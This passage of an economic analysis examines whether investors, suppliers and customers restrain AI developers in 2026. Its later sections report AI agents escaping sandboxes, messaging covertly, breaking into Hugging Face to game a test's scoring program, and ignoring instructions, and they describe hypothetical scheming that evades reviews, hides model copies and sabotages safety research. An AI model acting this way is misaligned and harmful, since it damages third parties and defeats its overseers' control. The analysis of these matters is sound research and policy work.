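Selling shares can hurt a company indirectly by lowering its share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares and makes employees' shares less valuable. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) concludes that selling has had too little effect on the cost of capital to change companies' decisions. When ethical investors refuse to hold certain companies, other investors have to hold more of those shares and demand a higher return for the extra risk. The increase is small if most investors are willing to buy and other shares behave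 similarly. The paper advises ethical investors to buy shares and use their votes instead.

That advice is harder to apply at Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. Other shareholders cannot outvote them, and selling shares has little effect. The remaining options are to persuade the founders and trustees or to go to court.

Some shareholders cannot choose to sell. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on December 21, and funds that track the index must then buy its shares even if their managers think the company is reckless. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports estimates that these purchases will total about $6 billion. That is only about half of one per cent of the company's value, so the purchases matter more as an example of how index funds work than as support for the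 share price.

### OpenAI raises money after its incidents

OpenAI is a harder test, because it needed new money just after its safety failures became public. In August 2026 it reported that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. In late September it said it was pausing training and other work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

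*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that between those two announcements, OpenAI wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion while investors were offering $1.2 trillion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding* (2026) reports that by the end of September, the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It had also postponed its stock market listing.

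OpenAI got a lower valuation than it wanted. On November 6 it received the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with the whole round expected to raise $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The reported reason for the smaller target was concern about whether heavy spending on AI infrastructure could last. Safety may have played some part, since a company that has to stop training its best models will probably earn less. But the final valuation was slightly above the $1.2 trillion that investors had reportedly offered before the September pause, and almost 50% above the $852 billion they had agreed to in March. Any effect of the incidents on investors was too small to see in these figures, which come mostly from unnamed sources.

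Even a clear safety discount would have cost OpenAI little. If both valuations exclude the new money, raising $20 billion would give the new investors about 1.41 per cent of the company at a $1.4 trillion valuation and about 1.57 per cent at $1.25 trillion. The existing owners would give up only an extra 0.16 per cent of the company, although the lower price would also reduce the paper value of their shares.

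The same proportional fall in valuation would hurt a small laboratory more than it hurt OpenAI. Suppose the laboratory is worth $2 billion and needs to raise another $1 billion. The new investors would get a third of the company at that valuation, but almost 36 per cent after the fall. Charging more for capital therefore works best on developers that need to raise a lot compared with what they are worth, and has the least effect on the largest developers, whose models are probably the most dangerous.

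### The investor who owns a little of everything

Some investors have a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders. A large pension fund or index fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so if one of them causes widespread damage, the fund loses money on many of the others. Condon makes this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A diversified investor can lose more from the damage an oil company's emissions do to the rest of its portfolio than it earns from the oil company's profits.

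In the earlier example, the owners of a developer worth $1 trillion would not pay $2 billion to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Suppose that $4 trillion of the damage would fall on other listed companies. A fund that owns 5 per cent of every company, including the developer, would bear $100 million of the cost and avoid an expected loss of $250 million, so it would want the developer to pay.

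This argument holds despite limited liability, which caps the fund's losses on the developer's shares but not on its other shares. Limited liability still protects the fund from paying for harm to people who own no shares. If less than $1 trillion of the damage fell on other listed companies, the fund would gain nothing by removing the risk. An attack on a hospital could kill many patients without noticeably affecting the stock market.

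A diversified investor may also want a model released sooner than its developer does. Suppose a new model would raise the profits of all the other companies in the market by $100 billion a year, and that making it safe would take six weeks and prevent $5 billion in expected losses across the market. The delay would cost those companies about $11.5 billion, so the investor would prefer that the developer skip the safety work. Diversified investors bear more of the harm from a model but also receive more of its benefits, so they gain from safety work only if the harm it prevents is larger than the benefits lost to the delay.

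Even a fund that wants more safety may leave the work to others. Suppose hiring experts and running a campaign would cost $20 million, with a 10 per cent chance of success. The fund would gain $150 million if the campaign succeeded, so its expected gain is only $15 million and it does nothing. The campaign would be worthwhile if all the owners shared the cost, but each would prefer someone else to pay. Index funds have a particular reason to hold back, because they compete on low fees and a rival that spent nothing would benefit just as much.

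Competition among funders also weakens the threat to withhold money. OpenAI's latest round includes American fund managers, venture capitalists, the Japanese company SoftBank and a group from the United Arab Emirates. If one of them had insisted on an independent audit, OpenAI could have turned to the others. OpenAI would find it much harder to refuse a condition that all of them demanded, but investors who think the company is a bargain have little reason to risk losing their place in the round.

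Investors with stakes in several developers could still reduce the pressure to race. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each gained by cutting its testing whatever the other did. An investor with equal stakes in both would want both to be careful, because their combined return is 120 if both are careful, 112 if one cuts its testing and 108 if both do. But the investor would need influence over both companies, and competition authorities might object if it persuaded two rivals to slow down together.

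### When suppliers are also investors

The companies closest to this position sell chips and computing power to the developers. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and in February it committed $50 billion to OpenAI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, committed $30 billion to OpenAI. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

Nvidia and Microsoft also took part in Anthropic's listing. They were among seven chip and cloud companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting Class N shares at $83 each alongside the public sale, according to Ali's *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and TSMC among the others.

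A supplier that invests in a developer has less need to scrutinize it than an ordinary investor does. Suppose a chip maker invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. If half the price of each chip is profit, the chip maker gets $2 billion back at once, so its stake has a net cost of only $2 billion. An investment that looks too risky to a pension fund could still make sense to the supplier.

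A chip maker's sales to a developer it has invested in can also give it a reason to oppose caution. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the developer's orders by $3 billion, costing the chip maker $1.5 billion in profit. The measure would also remove a 10 per cent risk of an accident that would cut the developer's value by a fifth. If the chip maker's stake is worth $4 billion, removing that risk would save it an expected $80 million, so it would prefer the developer not to adopt the measure. A cloud company that lost the same profit but held a $100 billion stake would save an expected $2 billion and support the measure.

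Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, so they have much more reason to care about its safety than a chip maker with a few billion dollars in Class N shares. Amazon recorded a gain of $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in a single quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and an accident could wipe out such a gain just as quickly. But both companies also expect more than $100 billion in payments from Anthropic for computing, and both develop AI models that compete with Claude.

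These suppliers have leverage even with non-voting shares, because developers need their chips and computing power. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have enough computing power to meet customer demand. A cloud company could make its next contract conditional on an independent safety audit, which the developer would find harder to ignore than a shareholder's letter. No supplier is publicly known to have withheld chips or computing power from a frontier developer over safety. A supplier that tried would risk losing the order to a competitor, unless other suppliers made the same demand.

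## Developers that have no product or no business customers

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the example Brundage and colleagues gave, has investors and chip suppliers but has never sold anything. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, where he was chief scientist.

### One goal and one product

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever ruled out selling anything before the company reached that goal. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, he compared the safety he had in mind to nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety".

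Investors funded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) before it had a product. ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm* reports that SSI had ten employees when it raised its first billion dollars. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists three funding rounds.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
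| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn | SSI named investors; the valuation comes from press reports |
| April 2025 | $2bn | $32bn | Press reports |
| July 2026 | $5bn, from Nvidia | Not public | The companies confirmed a "substantial" investment; the amount comes from press reports |

The Nvidia figure is well supported but unconfirmed. Bloomberg reported it first, and Seetharaman reported the same figure for Reuters, citing one person briefed on the deal. A source for The Information said only that it was several billion dollars, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. News reports after the deal put SSI's total funding at $7 billion to $8 billion, and the three rounds add up to $8 billion. Company-profile websites give totals from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and FutureSearch calls the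 highest one fabricated.

Press reports put SSI's valuation at $32 billion, but that figure predates the Nvidia deal by more than a year. A $5 billion investment by Nvidia would have bought about 13.5 per cent of the company at that valuation and less than 5 per cent at $100 billion.

In late August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor in SSI, said that the company's first model would arrive within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). By November SSI had published no model, product or paper, and no launch has become publicly known since. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38 per cent to 8 per cent. It gives a 42 per cent chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

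### What outsiders can see and withhold

The first of the five links, exposure, is weak at SSI because no customer has to answer for the system's mistakes. Investors can lose their money, but even $5 billion is a small risk for Nvidia. In the six months before the announcement, Nvidia added $31 billion to its stakes in private companies and made a profit of $118 billion. Losing its entire SSI investment would cost about 4 per cent of that profit.

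Very few people can observe SSI's work. Nvidia (2026) said that it made the deal after obtaining "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research, which shows that SSI will let in an outsider who has something it needs. The announcement does not mention a safety assessment, and Sutskever called the research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia may have asked about safety privately, but it publicly endorsed only the promise of the research.

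Seetharaman's sources said the deal came together within weeks, which leaves little time for a thorough safety review. However, Nvidia already knew something about SSI, because it had invested in the company by April 2025, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025).

Even a good review might soon be out of date. Globes relays unconfirmed speculation that SSI has built a model that keeps learning while people use it by updating its weights. If this is true, a test in January might reveal little about the same model in June.

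The public cannot boycott a company that sells nothing, so pressure has to come from investors and suppliers, who can refuse money or chips. The effect of a refusal would depend on its timing. SSI employs only about 50 people, so salaries alone would take a long time to exhaust $8 billion, but computing costs could exhaust it sooner. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports SSI's statement that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Faster spending would send SSI back to its investors sooner, and they could then set conditions. But if SSI promised to become safer in return, most outsiders could not check whether it had.

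### SSI's argument for having no customers

SSI presents its lack of products as a safety measure, saying that its business model leaves safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The experience of Anthropic, which does sell products, gives this argument some support. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions, and its paying customers want computing power that the company could otherwise use for tests. SSI can spend three extra months on a test without customer complaints or a fall in quarterly revenue.

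OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that pausing work on the company's most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was in a price war with Anthropic at the time. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, yet abandoned a new flagship model because it often ignored instructions. The next day OpenAI launched a cheaper model. A company under heavy commercial pressure can therefore hold back, at least once its failures are public, but doing so weakens its competitive position.

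SSI is still under pressure to be first, even though it avoids the pressure to sell. It has committed in a statement to moving as fast as possible, and a laboratory that thinks the first superintelligence will matter enormously has a reason to hurry even without customers.

Safe Superintelligence's insulation from commercial pressure depends partly on patient investors. Globes reports that some of them are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. It names no source for this, but investors have an obvious incentive to push for a product. That pressure can create a deadline before the company has any customers to question the product's safety.

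A company that gradually releases its models learns from the small failures that users find. If SSI keeps everything secret until the end, it could skip that stage and discover its mistakes with a much more powerful system. Sutskever seems to have moved towards favouring a gradual approach. According to FutureSearch, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

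### How to tell the two effects apart

Selling to customers could make a developer hurry, but also make it answer harder questions. Comparing SSI with Anthropic would not separate these effects, because the companies also differ in staff, money and the power of their models. In addition, SSI has published nothing to compare.

A change within one company would be more informative. If SSI started selling, an auditor could compare how long it tested its models before and after, and use a similar laboratory that still sold nothing as a check on wider trends. If average testing time fell from 12 weeks to 8 at SSI and from 12 to 11 at the other laboratory, selling would explain about three of the four lost weeks.

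Testing might get shorter only because tools have improved, so the auditor would also have to count the serious faults each company missed. These should become more common as launch dates approach if commercial pressure is the stronger effect, and rarer if customer scrutiny is stronger, especially where the faults harm customers directly. If data leaks fell but companies got no better at preventing their models from helping with weapons, that would suggest customers were protecting only themselves.

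A laboratory's response to bad news that no outsider would have heard is also revealing. SSI could keep dated records of the experiments it stopped for safety reasons and let an auditor read them later. If the records showed that SSI had secretly given up valuable experiments, they would be good evidence for its argument, since neither customers nor publicity could have forced it to stop.

Drug companies provide the closest existing evidence. In a 2004 working paper, *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with younger ones that had never successfully developed a drug. The younger companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, but their second-phase results were much less promising. The pattern was stronger among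 younger companies with large cash reserves.

Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to abandon it. Their study concerns unpromising drugs, not dangerous ones, and cancer drugs are very different from AI models. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that ample money and freedom from sales pressure are enough to make a company stop when it should. SSI has both, and by its own account it has only one product in development.

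### Other developers without business customers

SSI belongs to a wave of new research laboratories, often called neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a report by *The Economist* that counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, so at least 19 had not. SSI accounts for about a third of the money raised.

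Many of these laboratories may never build a dangerous model. FutureSearch does not expect even SSI to reach the frontier until about April 2031. The lack of customers will matter much more if one of them reaches the frontier, and a laboratory that publishes nothing could do so without outsiders noticing.

Meta has enormous revenue, but nearly all of it comes from advertising, and most people who use its AI assistant pay nothing. Advertisers can apply pressure, as they did in July 2020, when more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook over hate speech. Facebook agreed to an outside audit of its controls on what appears near advertisements. But the boycott cost the company little, since it had millions of other advertisers, and its revenue for that quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. Advertisers also have less reason to ask whether a model can help someone attack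 a hospital than to ask what appears near their advertisements.

People can use open-weight models without signing a contract or paying anything. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced an open-weight model in November 2026. ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company first offered the model only through Tinker, its platform for customising models, and planned to publish the full model a week later, after outside experts had finished testing its safety.

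Open publication lets any researcher examine a model without the developer's permission. But researchers who find a serious fault cannot make the developer withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Outside testing is therefore most useful while the developer can still decide not to publish. Thinking Machines chose to have it done at that stage, although no buyer is known to have insisted on it.

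Some developers depend on a parent company or a government. xAI can rely on SpaceX, and the government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. Such a funder can have more power than any customer, since it can replace the managers, cancel the budget, and see any information it asks for. Whether this power makes the laboratory safer depends on what the funder wants, and a government that wants a military advantage may be as impatient as any investor.

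### Staff, suppliers and founders

A secretive laboratory's own staff are best placed to notice danger, and at SSI each of them is hard to replace. If ten people resigned, the company would lose about a fifth of its workforce. OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, but they did so to restore Altman rather than to make a model safer.

SSI was still able to raise money after losing a founder. Gross, then its chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025, after SSI had reportedly rejected Meta's takeover bid. A year later, SSI raised more than in all its earlier rounds combined. Nothing suggests that Gross left over safety, however, so investors had no reason to treat his departure as a safety warning.

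Other employees have made their warnings public. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and told *Wired* that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". Coxon argued that competition makes it harder to put safety first. Staff can also speak out together, as in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Both kinds of protest depend on employees' willingness to speak. At a company with 50 employees, even an anonymous complaint may be easy to trace, and anyone who owns shares would be risking their own money.

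Suppliers of computing power have leverage over every type of developer, including those with no revenue. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until the Nvidia deal, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google's parent, Alphabet, also invests in SSI. But if Google had demanded a safety audit as a condition of supply, SSI could have turned to Nvidia, which was eager to take business from Google.

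Nvidia also gains when more laboratories want more chips. Nvidia welcomed a "golden age of new AI labs and startups" when it announced its results for the quarter to July 2026, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "compute is revenue". Nvidia has a similar agreement with Thinking Machines, under which it invests in the company and plans to supply at least a gigawatt of computing systems.

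Founders can choose to restrain their companies. Sutskever helped to remove a chief executive he no longer trusted, started a company with safety in its name and reportedly turned down Meta's money. These choices are better evidence of his intentions than a mission statement is. But this kind of restraint is not market discipline, because no outsider can enforce it. Sutskever has already softened his plan to release nothing before reaching superintelligence, perhaps for good reasons, and he didn't need anyone's permission to do so.

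SSI might also behave well because it hopes to sell something later. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) cites Sutskever's estimate that AI with human-like learning will become superhuman in 5 to 20 years. In the franchise model, with a 10 per cent discount rate and a 10 per cent yearly risk of failure, a $32 billion valuation implies profits of about $19 billion a year if they begin after five years, or about $390 billion a year if they begin after 20.

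Investors who expect profits on this scale have a lot to lose if SSI fails. They have less reason to worry about a smaller accident, especially one the public may never hear about. A later customer could ask for the company's old safety records, but SSI would have chosen what to write down and what to hand over.

### How biotechnology companies differ

Biotechnology companies can also spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars before they sell anything. But in the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives an experimental drug to any volunteer. The application includes the results of animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The company must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. An independent ethics board must also approve the plan.

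Once a drug trial begins, the company must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. These duties apply because people are taking the drug, so a company with no revenue and no plan to sell for ten years has the same duties as a large manufacturer.

The rules also give investors more information. Outsiders can learn about a hold or a failed trial and price it in long before the company has customers. SSI's investors have no comparable event to watch. Nvidia got a private look at the research, and everyone else had to infer from its investment that it liked what it saw.

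Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a trial is safe. In March 2006, six healthy men in London took an experimental drug in a trial that British regulators had approved. The drug came from TeGenero, a small German company with nothing on the market. All six men suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. TeGenero became insolvent within months, so the men could not rely on its future profits for compensation. European regulators then tightened their guidance for first trials in humans, including how to choose the first dose and how long to wait between dosing volunteers.

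The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest on timing. A drug normally endangers people only once someone takes it, so regulators can require permission before the first dose. An AI model may cause harm before its developer offers it to anyone, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A similar rule for AI would have to apply earlier, perhaps before a developer trains a very large model or connects it to the internet. Regulators would also have to rely on tests that are less established than those for drugs.

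American rules on dangerous germs may be a closer parallel. A laboratory must register with the government before it possesses certain viruses, bacteria or toxins, even if it never sells anything or lets them leave the building.

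## Models that stay inside the company that built them

A company with millions of customers can have a model that none of them has used. Those customers can stop buying the company's other products, but they may not know that the model exists, and the company may value the model more than their business.

### Why a company keeps its best model

Developers normally use a model themselves before they release it, partly because they need time to test it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and waited more than a year to release Voice Engine, a model that generates speech. A developer may also hold a model back because it fears what criminals could do with it, or because it wants to hide its progress from competitors, who could study a released model and build on it.

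The strongest commercial reason to keep a model internal is that it may help build the next one. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a company that automated their work might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an early example, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and kept for its own engineers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's more recent claim that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average. Even if the true gain is much smaller, a company would have good reason to use such a model for its own research.

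### When research is worth more than sales

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power. Each unit earns 10 if used to serve customers and 15, in today's money, if used for research. The developer will put all 100 units into research, earning 1,500 instead of 1,000, and a customer boycott would then cost it nothing.

Research probably becomes less productive as a company puts more computing power into it. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, and each unit earns 10 if sold to customers. In research, the first 40 units would earn 15 each and the other 60 only 6 each. The company would use 40 units for research and sell 60, earning 1,200 in total. If every customer left, it could move the 60 units into research and still earn 960. It would lose only a fifth of its earnings, even though sales had brought in half, and it would keep using the first 40 units for research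 either way.

Customers have more influence if the research pays off only through later sales. If the chance that they would reject the next model were above one in three, the expected return on research would fall below 10 and the company would do better to sell. But customers would have to threaten to reject the model over work they cannot see. The company also needs cash in the meantime. Anthropic could not afford to stop selling, given its computing commitments, even if research were worth more.

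High research returns also make safety more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Monitoring work that uses 100 units of computing power would therefore take another 20 units. Those 20 units cost the company 200 if it could have sold them, but 300 if it could have used them for research.

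A developer has its own reasons to be careful, because it doesn't want competitors to steal its models or the models to cheat on their tasks. AI Frontiers argues that these reasons are too weak, because the best security is expensive and slows research. Some of the work, such as fixing free software that everyone uses, helps competitors just as much. And a company that waits for a scandal before it invests may not be able to build good security in time.

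### How danger could grow unseen

Outsiders knew very little about how developers used their own models internally in April 2025, when Stix and her co-authors wrote about the subject. Most of them were at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They argue that developers have less incentive to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers, because safety improves a product's reputation and makes it more useful to buyers. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, so staff may prefer to work without them. Researchers already use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

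An internal model may also be able to do more than a customer's chatbot. If it is used for research, it may need to read the company's code, run experiments on the company's chips and change the software that trains later models.

The first danger Stix and colleagues describe is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Suppose a company tells a model to improve its AI research. The model cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. The model then finds that reviews and approvals slow it down and learns to get around them. Eventually it might hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research or influence how the company trains the next model. Customers would see none of this, and the company's staff could miss it too, because the model would be hiding it.

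Staff would have less time to notice if research also sped up. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If E₀ is efficiency today, efficiency after t years is:

E(t) = E₀ · 3^t

They then suppose that an AI researcher raises the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. To find how long a normal year's progress would then take, they solve 9^t = 3, which gives t = 0.5, or six months. This doubles the rate of progress, although they describe it as tripling. Tripling the rate would mean a yearly improvement of a factor of 27, and a normal year's progress would take four months. The calculation shows what would follow from a faster pace, but it assumes the acceleration and so doesn't show how likely it is.

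Outsiders often judge AI progress by trying new products or watching companies build data centres. Neither method would work if a company made progress through better software and released nothing.

The second danger is that if only a few executives or researchers are allowed to use a very powerful model, they could use it for political persuasion, cyberattacks or even a coup. A traditional coup needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Stix and colleagues worry that AI could do much of the helpers' work.

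One proposal combines several layers of protection. Before using an advanced model internally, a company would test it for scheming and check that its controls would work even if the model tried to defeat them. The company would write rules on which staff and AI systems could use the model, and for what. A technical team would monitor its use, and a separate board, possibly with outside members or government officials, would make the final decisions. The company would share its test results with cleared staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with the government.

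These recommendations are addressed to the companies, which could ignore them. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer something in return, such as access to energy or help with security. This could work on a developer without customers, since it would still need electricity and protection from spies.

### What the companies and outside reviewers found in 2026

In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, carried out the first outside check on these worries. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could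 start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

The review was voluntary, and its terms favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove private information about itself. METR also admits that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

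A case OpenAI described in July shows how hard it is to judge an internal model by its results. The model worked on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in mathematics. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that found it, but they can't learn from the proof how the model behaved while producing it.

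Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of how it could be misused. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, reportedly in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes how Anthropic gave access to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. There were soon reports that unauthorised users had also gained access to the model.

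Anthropic's staff were already using the model widely in the later stages of its development. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company allowed 24 hours to test the model's alignment before opening it to wide internal use. Letting staff use the model while withholding it from the public isn't necessarily inconsistent, because staff are much less likely than criminals to use it for an attack. But withholding it from the public did not reduce the risk that the model itself would misbehave inside the company.

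### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents misbehaved and harmed other companies. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. In much of this training, the agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to one of the internal models.

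OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make it look as if they had found the answers legitimately. OpenAI says that its version of the program did not check how the answers were found.

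The incident supports the argument that internal models may get weaker protection. OpenAI had not applied its customer safeguards to these tests. When it later ran a similar test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these findings itself and with hindsight, but they suggest that it already had useful protections and had not extended them to its riskiest tests.

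OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. It says that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system. But the leaders of that response did not understand how the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

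Market discipline had little chance to work here. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data, so customers had no failure of their own to complain about. The first company to report the harm was Hugging Face, a victim that had not agreed to take part in the test. It noticed because the agents had broken into its systems, and it might have learned nothing if they had caused damage only inside OpenAI.

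The attack also exposes a gap in Brundage and colleagues' definition of internal deployment, because a company could argue that a model taking a test is not in economically relevant use. A safety rule that applied only once a model was in such use might therefore not have covered this attack.

### Who made the companies stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back several times in 2026. The table gives the causes they stated.

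| What the company held back | Stated cause | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal access to its long-running research model | Unwanted behaviour during internal use | Yes, with added safeguards |
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and the possible hacking ability of its Astra model | Yes |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | The same | Yes, on August 28 |
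| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September 2026 | A research model gained limited internet access | Yes, on October 1 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It often ignored instructions in tests | No, OpenAI scrapped the release |
| Anthropic: training of its next-generation model, from November 30, 2026 | More time for security and alignment; no particular incident | Not before about January 11, 2027 |

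Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the date of the company's largest run. Anthropic has separately paused releases of new advanced models, and no end date is publicly known.

In all six cases the company presented the decision as its own and did not cite pressure from customers, investors or a government. The same was true of Mythos Preview. Just Security points out that no regulator could have ordered Anthropic to hold that model back or stopped the company from releasing it. But companies choose which reasons to publish, so unstated pressures could have played a part.

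Concern about customers is the most plausible unstated influence on OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that ignores instructions is dangerous if it can act on its own, but it is also a bad product, so OpenAI could have made the same decision based on sales alone. Concern about sales explains the training pauses less well, because those models had not failed any customers.

Investors may have preferred caution to another public failure. OpenAI was trying to raise money in September, and Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days when it announced its delay. But no investor is publicly known to have asked for either pause. Fear of new laws could also have mattered, although neither company gave it as the reason.

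Publicity probably played a part in OpenAI's summer pause. The company had seen warning signs in May, but it halted this work only after the attack in July. Its leaders had missed the earlier signs, so they may have understood the danger only then. The company may also have found it easier to stop once the attack was public. Its announcement cited a second reason for the pause, early evidence that Astra might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety policy.

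The suspension of the long-running research model is better evidence that a company can restrain itself. OpenAI found the problem during its own monitoring, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it if OpenAI had not chosen to publish the story. However, outsiders might also not have heard if OpenAI had found similar problems in other models and carried on.

How much a company loses by pausing research is also evidence about its motives. OpenAI says that its new security work has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the earlier example, a company that stops research on one unit of computing power gives up 15, but if customers are waiting, it can sell that unit for 10 and lose only 5. A developer with more demand than it can meet, as Anthropic has had, may therefore lose fairly little from a training pause, as long as the delay does not make it lose its lead.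 Safe Superintelligence has no customers to buy the spare capacity, so it would lose the full 15.

The public did not learn that the September pause had ended until October 23, when OpenAI announced that it had restarted training on October 1, after 11 days. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped and reached the internet, and that OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

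### What outsiders would need to know

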